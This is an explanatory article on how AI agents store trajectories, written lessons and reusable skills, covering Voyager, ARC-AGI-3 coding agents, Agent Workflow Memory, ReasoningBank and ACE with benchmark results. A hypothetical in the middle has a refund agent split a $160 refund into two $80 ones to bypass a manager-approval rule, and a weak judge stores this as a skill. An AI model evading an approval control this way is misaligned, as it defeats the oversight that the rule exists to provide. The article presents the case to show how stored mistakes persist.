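# Persistent skill libraries and memory in AI agents: how stored procedures are reused and how stored mistakes persist

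## What an AI agent can keep from one task to the next

An AI agent is a language model that completes a task in several steps, using tools or acting in some environment. For example, it might query a database or fill in a form, read the result and choose the next step. The software around the model, called its harness, supplies the tools and assembles the text that the model receives. An episode is one attempt at one task, from start to finish. Many agents also have an external memory, made up of files or a database outside the model that persist between episodes. It may hold records of past attempts, advice drawn from them, or whole procedures to reuse. A skill library is a collection of procedures that the agent can search and add to.

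Without such a store, an agent keeps nothing from one episode to the next. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute its output from the text in its context window. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so nothing carries over from one call to the next. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023), a framework that sorts agents by their memories and actions, calls language models "stateless" for this reason. Within an episode, the harness resends the earlier steps with each call, but the agent loses that history when the episode ends. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent skills, gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same common type of bug a hundred times and still approaches the next one as if it were new.

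A longer context window only delays the loss. Even a window of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) fills up, as the engineer Osmani notes in *Long-running Agents*, and the model's performance gets worse well before the window is full.

### Four places where experience can live

Suppose an agent files refund requests for an online shop. It tries to refund a $140 lamp, but the accounting system rejects the form. The agent searches the shop's policy pages and finds that refunds above $100 need an approval code from a manager. It obtains the code, resubmits the form and receives a confirmation number. What it learned could be kept in the model's weights, in the current context, in a stored trajectory, or in a stored lesson or skill.

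To put it into the weights, a developer would train the model further on the episode. The agent would then need no lookup, but Sumers and colleagues describe this kind of training as slower and more expensive than storing text. Further training can also cause catastrophic forgetting, which means it damages abilities the model already had. Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason not to change the weights in *Skill-Pro*, a method for learning skills without training. A developer also can't open the weights and correct the sentence about $100.

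On Monday, the agent gets the second form right because the rule is already in its context. Some harnesses extend the context by compaction, which replaces older turns with a summary so that work can continue in a fresh window. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026) that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the term "agent memory" only for knowledge from experience that the agent keeps across sessions. This excludes compaction, learning within a single conversation, and changes to the weights.

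A trajectory is a record of what the agent observed and did during an episode, and how the episode ended. Saving it doesn't require deciding which parts are useful. The record of Monday contains the rejected form, the detours through the policy pages and the successful second attempt, so an agent that reads it later has to work out again which part mattered.

A written lesson is a rule, summary or strategy that someone, usually a language model, has inferred from trajectories and stored as text, such as "Refunds above $100 need a manager's approval code." A skill is a stored procedure for a recurring kind of task, written as code, text or both, with some indication of when to use it. A refund skill would be to check the amount, request a code if the amount requires one, fill in the form and wait for the confirmation number. Lessons and skills are far shorter than the trajectories behind them,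 and whoever writes them has to interpret those trajectories and can get them wrong. If the $100 limit applied only to electrical goods, the lesson would be missing that restriction, although Monday's trajectory would still contain the policy page that states it.

Researchers often describe these stores with terms from psychology. Episodic memory holds particular events, semantic memory holds general knowledge, and procedural memory supports skills and routines of action. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of agent memory, traces the distinction between the first two to Tulving's work of 1972. A trajectory is usually classed as episodic, a lesson such as the $100 rule as semantic, and a skill as procedural, but these classifications are loose and researchers disagree about them. Sumers and colleagues class the model's weights as an implicit form of procedural memory, while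 *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) puts them under semantic memory. Mi and colleagues count even distilled lessons as largely episodic, since the agent must still read them and reason its way to an action. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) instead divides memory into factual, experiential and working memory. It is safer to describe what a given system stores, whether a record, a statement inferred from records, or a procedure.

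### The memory loop

On Tuesday a customer wants money back for a $160 coffee machine. Write x for this task, M for the store of trajectories and S for the store of lessons and skills. The context has limited room, so the harness first selects entries from both stores within a budget b, a cap on their number or length. This selection is retrieval:

c = R(x, M, S, b)

The agent then acts. At each step the model, with its weights unchanged, chooses an action a given the task, the retrieved entries c and the history h of the episode so far:

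a ~ π(a | x, c, h)

The agent's policy, π, is a probability distribution over possible actions. If c contains Monday's lesson, the agent will probably request the code before it starts the form and avoid the rejection.

At the end there is a new trajectory τ, and something has to judge the outcome, y. For a refund the confirmation number may serve. In other settings the judge is a program's test suite, a person, or a language model that reads the trajectory and gives an opinion. Last comes the update of both stores:

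(M, S) ← U(M, S, τ, y)

The update U adds τ to M and may also add a newly inferred lesson or skill to S. A careful designer includes an admission check at this step, a test that an entry must pass before the system stores it for reuse. For example, the shop could replay a new refund skill on a few old requests. U also includes maintenance, which means merging duplicates, correcting entries and deleting those that no longer hold.

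All the learning in this loop happens in M and S. Mi and colleagues make that explicit by splitting the agent's behaviour into two factors, the probability of selecting a skill ω from the pool Ω in situation s, and the probability of an action given that skill:

π(ω, a | s) = μ(ω | s, Ω) · π(a | s, ω)

They keep the selection rule μ and the language model fixed and change only the pool of stored text, so any improvement has to come from that text, which anyone can read and edit.

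Anthropic's developer documentation for its *Memory tool* describes a simple commercial version of the loop, in which Claude can view, create, edit, rename and delete files in a directory. An automatic instruction tells the model to check the directory before doing anything else, and warns that its context might be reset at any moment, losing whatever it has not written down. In the documentation's example, a user asks for help with a customer's ticket. Claude lists the directory, finds one file of customer-service guidelines and another of refund policies, and opens the guidelines before answering. The developer's application carries out each file operation. None of the commands checks whether a note is true, so judging notes and deciding which to keep are left to the model or to whatever checks the developer adds.

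Writing to memory is difficult because the agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next, a problem described in Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026). Better software does not remove this difficulty. On Monday, the agent can only guess that future requests will make the approval code more important than the colour of the lamp. Maintenance has had less attention than it needs. Sumers and colleagues remarked in 2023 that few agents modified or deleted what they had stored. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) coded 435 works on persistent agents and found that research still focused more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing, recovering or giving up what an agent has stored.

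### Finding an entry by similarity

The retrieval function R is often a similarity search over embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that a model computes from a piece of text in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The harness computes a vector for each entry when it stores it and another for each new task, and compares them. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

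cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose Tuesday's request about the coffee machine has the vector (0.8, 0.6), and the memory holds three entries:

| Stored entry | Vector | Cosine with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Skill: file a refund for a damaged item | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
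| Lesson: refunds above $100 need an approval code | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.80 |
| Trajectory: reset a customer's password | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 |

All these vectors have length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their components. For the skill, this is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. With a budget of two entries, the harness puts the skill and the lesson into the context and leaves out the password record. If the shop then raises its threshold to $200, the lesson becomes false, but its text and vector stay the same, so the same request still retrieves it with a score of 0.80. Similarity measures how closely an entry's subject matches the request, so checking whether the entry is correct, or still correct, requires other information.

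Retrieval methods vary. Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft and stores its skills as programs, retrieves them by embedding similarity. Generative Agents, a simulation of characters in a small town, also scores memories by how recent and how important they are, as Sumers and colleagues describe. In one variant of Skill-Pro, the harness compares the current situation with each skill's stated condition of use, keeps the few closest matches, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model reads the list of file names and opens the files that look relevant, without using embeddings.

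### What makes a stored procedure a skill

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, has for decades had a more exact way to specify when to use a procedure. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. I is the set of states in which the option may start, π is the policy that chooses actions while it runs, and β gives the probability that it stops in each state. In the paper's example, an option for opening a door is available only where there is a door. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option ends when the door is open. Because an option has a definite end, an agent can run one after another if the first ends in a state where the second may start, and the pair counts as a new option.

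Skills for language agents have the same three parts, written in sentences instead of mathematics. The refund skill starts when a customer asks for money back and the order exists in the system. Its procedure is the list of steps above. It stops when the system returns a confirmation number or has rejected the form twice, and after a second rejection the agent passes the request to a person. Mi and colleagues store these three parts in ordinary language. Jiang and colleagues add a callable interface, with a name, inputs and outputs, so that other programs can invoke the skill. They also explain what each part is for. The starting condition is needed to select the skill in the right situation, and the stopping condition is needed so that whatever called the skill can resume at the right time. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill more loosely,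 as an instruction document with optional supporting files and conditions of use, which is closer to the SKILL.md folders that many current agents load.

The set I defines exactly which states qualify, but a language model has to interpret a condition written as a sentence. Given "when a customer asks for money back", it must decide whether a complaint about a late parcel qualifies. A sound procedure can therefore still do harm if the model starts it in the wrong situation.

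A skill also differs from a tool, which performs a single operation such as submitting a form, and from a plan, which the agent makes for one task and then discards. Jiang and colleagues compare a tool to a system call and a skill to a library routine.

The idea of storing the result of reasoning to avoid repeating it is older still. ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking, and Soar, a general architecture for AI agents, both keep procedural memory as rules that pair conditions with actions, and both write new rules from experience. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes how they do this. When Soar has no rule that settles what to do next, it opens a subproblem and reasons its way to a result. Chunking then compiles that reasoning into a new rule, so Soar can skip the subproblem when the same conditions recur. ACT-R merges two rules that fired one after the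 other into a single rule. Soar can use its new rule at once, whereas ACT-R gives the merged rule a low utility, so that it replaces the original pair only after the system has derived it again several times. This works as a crude check on new rules. Designers of skill libraries must also decide how far to trust new procedures, but they have less protection because a language model can write almost anything into a skill. Sumers and colleagues judged writing new procedures "significantly riskier" than writing facts or episodes, since it can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

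An agent can reuse a stored procedure without working it out again, so it can also repeat a mistake stored in one. Suppose that on Wednesday the refund agent has no code and finds that one refund of $160 fails but two of $80 go through. The system returns two confirmation numbers, the judge records a success, and "split refunds above the limit" enters S as a skill. On Thursday the agent retrieves the skill for a similar request and follows its steps. It never opens the policy page that would have exposed the problem, because the skill is meant to save it that search.

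An agent that resets after every task cannot carry a mistake into the next one. Ding and colleagues point out that its designer can reason about safety one episode at a time, because the past is irrelevant if the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised. Once the agent has a persistent store, cleaning the prompt is no longer enough, because the fault is in the store and returns the next time the agent retrieves it. Such a fault can arise even without a bad decision. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites an experiment in which the facts changed after the agent had recorded them. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, compared with 0.31 for an agent with no memory.

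## Skills stored as programs: Voyager and later coding agents

An agent can store a procedure as a program instead of as written instructions. The computer then runs the steps, and when one fails, an error message often shows which. Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the Minecraft agent that retrieves its skills by embedding similarity, was an early example. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 without changing the model's weights and stored everything it learned in a library of JavaScript functions.

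Minecraft has no fixed goal. Players gather materials in a large generated world and craft them into tools, and better tools let them mine better materials. They progress from wooden tools to stone, iron and finally diamond. Later tasks repeat many steps from earlier ones, so the game is a good setting for stored procedures.

### How Voyager writes and stores a skill

One instance of GPT-4 acts as the curriculum, choosing the agent's tasks. Its prompt lists the agent's inventory, surroundings, health and position, along with the tasks the agent has completed or failed. It is instructed to choose tasks that help the agent discover as many different things as possible but aren't too hard. If the agent's inventory is empty, it might propose "Obtain a wood log."

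Another GPT-4 instance writes a function for the task. The harness runs the function in the game and returns any errors, plus messages about progress, for example that the agent can't make a stick because it needs two more planks. The model then rewrites the code. In one case, after an error showed that Minecraft has no acacia axe, GPT-4 changed the program to craft a wooden axe. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on to another task, though the curriculum may propose the failed one again later.

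Voyager uses a separate GPT-4 critic to check whether the task is complete. The critic receives the task and the agent's state after the run, and returns a verdict, with advice if the verdict is negative. If the task was to craft a wooden pickaxe and the inventory holds six planks, four sticks and a crafting table, the verdict is negative because the agent has the materials but no pickaxe. Voyager adds a program to the library only after a positive verdict.

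The smaller model GPT-3.5 then describes the program in at most six sentences, and the harness stores the program under the embedding of that description. For a new task, GPT-3.5 roughly suggests how to solve it, and the harness combines this suggestion with feedback from the game to form a search query. The harness then adds the five closest programs to the prompt, where GPT-4 can call or imitate them. When Wang and colleagues tested retrieval on 309 samples, the five results included the right skill 96.5% of the time.

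One skill that Wang and colleagues print in full, smeltFiveRawIron, turns raw iron into ingots. It checks the inventory for a furnace and, if there is none, calls craftFurnace, another skill from the library. A helper function searches the four neighbouring positions for an empty one. The skill then calls placeItem to put the furnace there and smeltItem to smelt five pieces of iron with coal. Wang and colleagues supplied these last two functions, which carry out many smaller steps. For instance, smeltItem moves the agent to the furnace, opens it, and for each piece inserts fuel and ore, waits twelve seconds and takes out the ingot.

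Voyager prompts GPT-4 to check for required items before using them, but smeltFiveRawIron never checks for coal or raw iron. If it finds no room for the furnace, it posts a chat message and returns without raising an error. A larger program that called it for ingots would then continue without them.

### What the library added

Over 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager collected 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the best of the other agents that Wang and colleagues adapted to Minecraft. The journal version of *Voyager* (Wang et al., 2024) lowers that ratio to 3.1. Those figures are for the whole system, so Wang and colleagues also ran Voyager without the library to isolate its effect. The two versions were about equally quick to make wooden tools (6 rounds with the library and 7 without) and stone tools (11 and 9). Iron tools took 21 rounds with the library and 29 without. Only the version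 with the library made a diamond tool, in one run out of three. Without the library, Voyager also tended to stop finding new items late in a run.

The researchers then emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four tasks it had not seen before. They also tested AutoGPT, a popular program that splits a goal into subgoals, with the skill library. The table gives the average number of prompting rounds in successful attempts, with the number of successes out of three in brackets.

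| Task | Voyager | Voyager without library | AutoGPT with library | AutoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3) | 36 (2) | 39 (1) | – (0) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3) | 30 (3) | 30 (1) | – (0) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3) | 27 (3) | – (0) | – (0) |
| Compass | 18 (3) | 26 (3) | 30 (2) | – (0) |

The library transferred to the new world. With it, AutoGPT succeeded in four of twelve attempts, up from none, and Voyager needed between a fifth and a half fewer rounds. But Voyager without any library still succeeded in eleven of twelve attempts, and it beat AutoGPT on every task even when AutoGPT had the library. Most of the gap between the two agents therefore came from other parts of Voyager. The library's main benefit there was speed, which Continual-ARC, a later test with its own program library, measures more directly.

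Removing the critic reduced the number of items found by 73%. That drop overstates the value of the admission check, because the agent also lost the critic's advice on failed attempts and its signal that a task was finished, so it used all four rounds on every task. Choosing tasks at random reduced the number of items by 93%, since many tasks were too hard when attempted out of order.

Voyager's results also depended heavily on Minecraft. The agent acts through Mineflayer, a programming interface that handles movement and pathfinding, so with one line of code it can find a type of block within 32 blocks, walk to it and collect it. It receives the game's state as text, including exact item counts. The language models had already learned enough about Minecraft that Wang and colleagues considered access to a wiki about the game optional. They also set the curriculum to avoid tasks that the critic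 couldn't check from the player's status, which ruled out placing, building, planting and trading. When they wanted Voyager to build a house, a person had to replace the critic, because the model couldn't see the result.

Even in this setting, the critic judges only the final state and has no record of how it came about. One example in its prompt treats rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that the agent killed a zombie, so an agent already carrying some would pass without a fight. The critic can also reject a real success, as when it failed to accept spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. A wrongly rejected program leads to another attempt, but a wrongly accepted one enters the library, where later programs may call it.

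Voyager remained unreliable with a newer model. When Shi, Yuan and Liu (2026) reran it with GPT-5-mini in *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*, it made a diamond tool in two of six runs. Its success rate on tasks it had already mastered also fell quickly as it learned new ones. Wang and colleagues had expected the library to reduce this kind of forgetting, but storing a program evidently doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep completing the task.

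### Checking a rule against the record

A more recent study, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026), followed an agent through a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules it had to discover. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has seven actions with no stated meaning. Its only feedback is a score that rises when it clears a level. A new level can change the layout, the objects or the winning condition, so Wu and colleagues treat each level as a separate task.

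Their first agent kept its memory as prose. It repeatedly summarised its notes, compressing 2,416 entries into 106. It guessed that a bar on the screen showed how many moves it had left, filed the guess under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS", and treated it as fact from then on. The summary had dropped the evidence, and the agent couldn't run a prose note as code to check it against what had happened in the game.

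The later agent writes Python scripts as well as notes. Its harness records every action and the resulting grid in a log, and tells the agent only where the log is. The agent has to write a script even to find out what the current grid looks like. It can also write a rule of the game as a function f, which predicts the next state from the current state s and the action a, and replay the log through it:

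f(s_t, a_t) = s_{t+1} for every recorded step t

Each action in the game counts against the score but running scripts does not, so the agent has good reason to test an idea on past moves before making new ones. If the prediction is wrong at some step, the rule is wrong at least there, and the agent knows where to look. If the guess about the bar had been a function of this kind, replaying past moves could have shown that it was wrong.

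A rule may still be wrong even if all its predictions match the records. Suppose the refund agent's records show two refunds that failed without an approval code, for a $140 lamp and a $160 coffee machine, and one for a $60 scarf that went through. A function that requires a code above $100 fits all three cases, but so does one with a limit of $120, and so does one that requires a code only for electrical goods above $100. Trying to refund a $150 coat without a code would show whether the rule covers only electrical goods, but the records contain no such case, and replaying them won't add one. The agent has to try something new or find the policy page.

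In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Wu and colleagues' first agent cleared the opening level on the theory that it could push boxes, then failed the second level by relying on the same theory. In another game, m0r0, the action that brings two markers together on level 4 drives them apart on level 5 and together again on level 6. In all three of its runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 applied the level 4 rule to level 5. Checking the rule against the log of level 4 could not have revealed the mistake, because the rule was true there. Wu and colleagues consider the most damaging error in their study to be carrying a fixed value into a level where it no longer holds.

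In two of the runs, the agent repaired its script by making the direction a parameter, a value it must supply each time it runs the program. On level 6 it tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. In the third run it only changed the stored value, which was wrong again on level 6. In its written notes, the agent recorded the direction as a fact for each level and never listed it as something to check on arrival. A refund skill could likewise take the approval limit as an input, so that the agent has to look it up before each refund.

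Another weakness was that the agent added to its notes but never removed anything. In one game it described the player as two cells wide, later declared this wrong in a section headed "KEY MECHANIC CORRECTION", and eighty actions after that restored the original description. Both versions stayed in the file, and nothing marked which one the agent had withdrawn. The agent could keep working despite such contradictions because it could still consult the log.

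Wu and colleagues did not compare prose and code under equal conditions, and their seven runs with the later agent differ from one another in model, prompt and limits on actions. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), Rodionov built an agent that wrote a program to model the game, simplified the program and checked it against past observations. The follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve...* (2026), added these features one at a time, which made it a more controlled test than Wu and colleagues' runs. The score compares the agent's use of actions with that of first-time human players, up to a maximum of 100.

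| Model and reasoning effort | Text only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four settings. The version with replay scored highest in every setting, sometimes narrowly, and used about two to three times as many tokens as the text version, after weighting for price. Its advantage may not come from replay alone, since it also received ready-made templates and checking tools. The text version could still write short scripts, so the experiment tests the effect of having to maintain a program and gives little evidence about working without code. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort,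 both versions completed all 183 public levels, scoring 96.0 with text and 98.8 with replay. Rodionov ran each game only once per setting, and chance can affect a single run considerably. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, for example, the replay version scored 4.8 on a game where it had scored 100 with a weaker model. Rodionov attributes this to tunnel vision, in which the agent persists with a mistaken idea.

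### How much programs reuse one another

Skill libraries are meant to let an agent combine old programs into new ones, so that each program is useful beyond the task it was written for. The agent in the ARC-AGI-3 study seldom used its scripts this way. Wu and colleagues traced 4,786 scripts and found 630 cases in which one script ran another. The older script came from an earlier level in only 33 of these cases. Of the 2,319 scripts the agent wrote before moving on to a new level, it abandoned 74%, neither rewriting them nor reusing any part of them.

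Most scripts hard-coded details of the current level. One simulator fixed the board at 19 rows and 19 columns, so it was useless on the next level, which had a different board. The agent usually wrote a new script and retyped the code that still applied. In one game it kept the five functions that expressed general rules and replaced the four that described the old level. The agent also lost little by discarding a script, because it could work out the contents again from the log.

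Researchers had seen low reuse before. LEGO-Prover writes formal mathematical proofs and stores lemmas, or intermediate results, for later proofs. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) describes one part of the system as writing proofs with the library's help while another keeps refining the library. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) examined which lemmas the system reused and concluded that the lemmas were too specific to help with other problems. When Shi and colleagues ran Voyager with the open model Qwen3-Coder-Next, hardly any program in its library was called by another. Voyager's retrieved programs may therefore help mostly as examples to imitate. The printed skills do call other skills, so composition happens, but you can't infer it from a library's size.

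### How a fault reaches the programs that call it

When one program does call another, it inherits the other's faults. Another function that Wang and colleagues print, craftWoodenPlanks, has a fault in how it handles missing logs. It searches the inventory for a log and stores the kind of wood it finds. If there is no log, it mines one but doesn't search again, so the stored value stays empty, the function has no type of plank to craft, and the next call fails. An agent that already holds a log never triggers this fault. After a failure, the mined log remains in the inventory, so a second attempt succeeds, and a critic that checks only the final state does not detect the fault.

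Suppose that craftWoodenPickaxe, a function for making a wooden pickaxe, calls the faulty craftWoodenPlanks. In an example from Wang and colleagues, mineCobblestone, a function for collecting stone, calls craftWoodenPickaxe when the agent has no pickaxe. If an agent started in a new world with an empty inventory and ran mineCobblestone, it would fail two calls down, and so would any program that relies on mineCobblestone. The agent would see that it failed to collect stone, although the code for collecting stone is sound. If it rewrote mineCobblestone, the fault in craftWoodenPlanks would remain, and every other program that calls craftWoodenPlanks could still fail.

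Shi and colleagues built a system that traces such failures to their origin. It records each call a program makes, with the state of the game before and after. When a task fails, a language model starts at the top-level program and works down through the recorded calls, deciding at each one whether the fault lies there or deeper. The system then makes repairs from the lowest program upwards, so that each caller can be adapted to changes in the programs it calls. In one case, it found that craftWoodenPickaxe specified too few planks, because the program counted the three needed for the pickaxe itself but left out those needed to make its two sticks. With GPT-5-mini, the full system made diamond tools in all six runs, while a version without the repair step made none in three runs.

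The diagnosis can be wrong. In one example, mining a block of obsidian yielded nothing, and the model gave lava as the cause when the pickaxe was too weak. The system applies each repair and runs the task again, so a wrong diagnosis usually shows up as another failure. The task success rate rose from 67% on the first attempt to 100% within three attempts.

Repairing a shared program for the sake of one caller can also break the others. Shi and colleagues found that failures in later tasks kept prompting changes to programs that already worked, and that performance went up and down as a result. They therefore made changes less likely the more reliable a program had proved. Write V for its reliability, which is its success rate minus a penalty for having few trials, and σ for the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probability of an update is

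P = 0.9 · σ(5 · (0.6 − V)) + 0.1

P is about 96% for a program with V = 0 and about 21% for one with V = 1. This protects good programs from unnecessary edits, but it also delays the repair of a fault that appears only in rare circumstances, such as the one in craftWoodenPlanks.

Calling a stored program at least lets an agent fix a fault once for every script that uses it. When an agent copies a function into a new script, it also copies any faults and must then correct each copy separately. In the ARC-AGI-3 study, code reached a later level more often by being copied (72 cases) than by a script calling an older one (33 cases).

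Written instructions can spread a fault in the same way if several tasks depend on the same text. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a skill for building servers that give AI agents access to other software. An agent using the skill failed one task because it opened a second database connection when it should have shared the first. It failed another because its server did not close the database when input ended. In both cases the agent had just read the same reference file, which had no rule for either situation. After the skill was revised, the agent passed both tasks and a third that had previously failed for both reasons.

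## Lessons written from past attempts: Agent Workflow Memory, ReasoningBank and ACE

Unlike a stored program, written advice leaves the model to adapt each step to what it finds. Two methods from 2023 had language models write such advice for themselves. *Reflexion* turns the feedback on an attempt, which may be only pass or fail, into a written summary and adds it to the agent's context for the next episode. Over 12 rounds, this raised success on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, by 22 percentage points over strong baselines. In *ExpeL*, an agent extracts insights from its experience on a set of training tasks and uses them on different tasks. The insights were few enough to fit in the context window together. Later systems store more and have to be more selective about what they keep and in what form.

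One web task shows how three of these systems differ. A customer of an online shop asks for the date of their first purchase. The account page shows a table of recent orders and links to the full order history. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which an agent without memory read only the recent orders and gave the date of the latest purchase.

### Agent Workflow Memory: routines with blanks

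In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had a language model extract routines, which they call workflows, from completed web tasks. Each workflow has a description of its goal and a series of steps. A step records the state of the page, the reasoning behind the next action, and the action itself, such as a click. They prompted the model to look for actions that recur across tasks and to replace whatever varies with a descriptive name. From a request to buy dry cat food and have it delivered, the model would extract the smaller routine of searching for a product and replace "dry cat food" with {product-name}. Workflows can also build on one another. On a map site, the agent first learned to find a place by its name, then later extended that routine to look up the place's zip code.

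For the first-purchase task, a workflow might open the account page, open {order-list} and report {detail} of {order}. The same workflow would also help with a question about the price of the last order. Whether it leads to the right list depends on the attempt it came from. The system can extract workflows in advance from examples that people have annotated, or during use from the agent's own attempts. During use, a language model judges each attempt without seeing the correct answer, and the system stores workflows only from attempts judged successful. If the model accepted the date from the recent orders, the workflow would send later attempts to the same table. If it rejected the date, the system would save nothing, and the agent could repeat the mistake.

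Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to test the version that learns during use. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on five websites, it completed 35.5% of the tasks. The same harness without workflows completed 15.0%, or 23.5% when it could also see each page's HTML code. Workflows reduced the average number of steps from 7.9 to 5.9. They also did slightly better than a system with 14 routines written by human experts, which completed 33.0%. WebArena generates many of its tasks from shared templates, so an agent might succeed by reusing solutions from nearly identical tasks. With only one task from each template, workflows still raised success from 20.5% to 33.2%.

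Replacing specific values with blanks seems to have mattered less than having examples to follow. For comparison, Wang and colleagues used simple rules to select distinct attempts, remove invalid actions and store the rest with their original values. This worked just as well on WebArena, at 35.6%, though it took slightly more steps. On Mind2Web, which covers a wider range of websites and scores each step, the extracted workflows did slightly better, with 45.1% of steps correct against 43.4%.

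Agent Workflow Memory also tested turning workflows into functions that the agent could call, but the agent called them in only 18.5% of tasks. One difficulty is that a function runs a fixed sequence of actions. If a flight-booking function enters "New York" and the site shows a list of nearby airports, the function continues without choosing one. An agent that reads the workflow as advice can choose an airport before continuing.

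### ReasoningBank: learning from failed attempts

ReasoningBank also learns from failed attempts. After each task, a language model writes at most three entries, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The model is given one prompt to explain why a successful attempt worked and a different prompt to explain what caused a failure and how to prevent it. For the first-purchase task, the failed attempt could lead to the entry "Check the complete history before answering a question about the earliest item." That advice would also apply to bank statements or a document's edit history.

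The model that runs the agent also judges its attempts, without access to the correct answers. It reads the request, the actions, the final page and the reply. On the shopping tasks, Ouyang and colleagues found that 72.7% of its verdicts were right. They then simulated judges of different accuracy by flipping correct verdicts at random. The agent's success varied little when the judge's accuracy was between 70% and 90%, and was highest with perfect verdicts. Random flips are a mild test, because a real judge that accepts the recent-orders answer once will probably accept it again, so its mistakes would accumulate around the same kind of task.

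The next table gives results on 684 WebArena tasks, with the average number of steps in brackets. The last column is for a variant that makes five attempts at each task and compares them.

| Model | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank | ReasoningBank, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% (9.7) | 44.1% (9.0) | 48.8% (8.3) | 51.8% (7.9) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% (8.8) | 47.6% (8.7) | 53.9% (7.4) | 56.3% (7.1) |
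| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% (8.0) | 40.8% (8.9) | 46.3% (7.3) | 48.8% (7.2) |

Workflows helped these newer models far less than they had helped GPT-4, and they slightly worsened Claude's results. Part of the reason may be that Ouyang and colleagues gave every system the same retrieval method, which fetches only the entries from the most similar past task, whereas the original system put a website's workflows into the context together.

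ReasoningBank used about 53,100 tokens per task, including those for judging attempts and writing entries. That was 4% more than the agent without memory used, while Agent Workflow Memory used about 59,400. ReasoningBank saved more steps when the agent succeeded. Successful shopping attempts fell from 6.8 steps to 4.7, and failed ones from 8.7 to 7.3. The agent completed 49.7% of the shopping tasks with entries from one past task in its context, but only 44.4% with entries from four.

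To measure what failures contribute, Ouyang and colleagues built the memory from successful attempts alone. The success rate on the shopping tasks was then 46.5%, compared with 49.7% when the memory included lessons from failures, a difference of about six tasks out of 187. Agent Workflow Memory has no separate way of handling failures, and its success rate fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when they added failed attempts.

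In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote skills from sets of five attempts, ranging from all successful to all failed, and tested them on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent completed 59% of trials without a skill, 75% with one written from five successes, 78% with one from three successes and two failures, and 52% with one from five failures. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, skills from five successes gave the best result, and skills from five failures again did slightly worse than no skill. Failures are most useful alongside a success, because a failed attempt can show which approach to avoid without containing one that works.

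The form of the memory also mattered. GPT-5.3-Codex completed only 45% of trials when it was given cleaned-up records of the steps in the five successful attempts instead of a skill. These records included detours and abandoned branches that the skills left out.

The five-attempt version of ReasoningBank makes such comparisons within a single task, so it needs five attempts at every task. Suppose two attempts at the first-purchase task return the date of the latest order, and three open the full history and find an earlier one. The disagreement shows that the recent orders were only part of the history, even if nobody supplies the right date. The model looks for what distinguishes the better attempts and writes up to five entries from the whole set. On the shopping tasks, a randomly chosen attempt succeeded 53.0% of the time, and the attempt the model picked as the best of five succeeded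 55.1% of the time. Without memory, the attempt picked as the best of five succeeded 42.2% of the time.

### ACE: adding entries without rewriting the rest

ReasoningBank only adds entries, so its store keeps growing. A method called Dynamic Cheatsheet instead has the model rewrite the whole memory after each task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, tracked such a memory on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments and music. After 60 steps the memory held 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved without any memory. They call this context collapse. The ARC-AGI-3 agent described earlier lost its evidence in a similar way when it summarised its notes, but here a single rewrite erased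 nearly everything.

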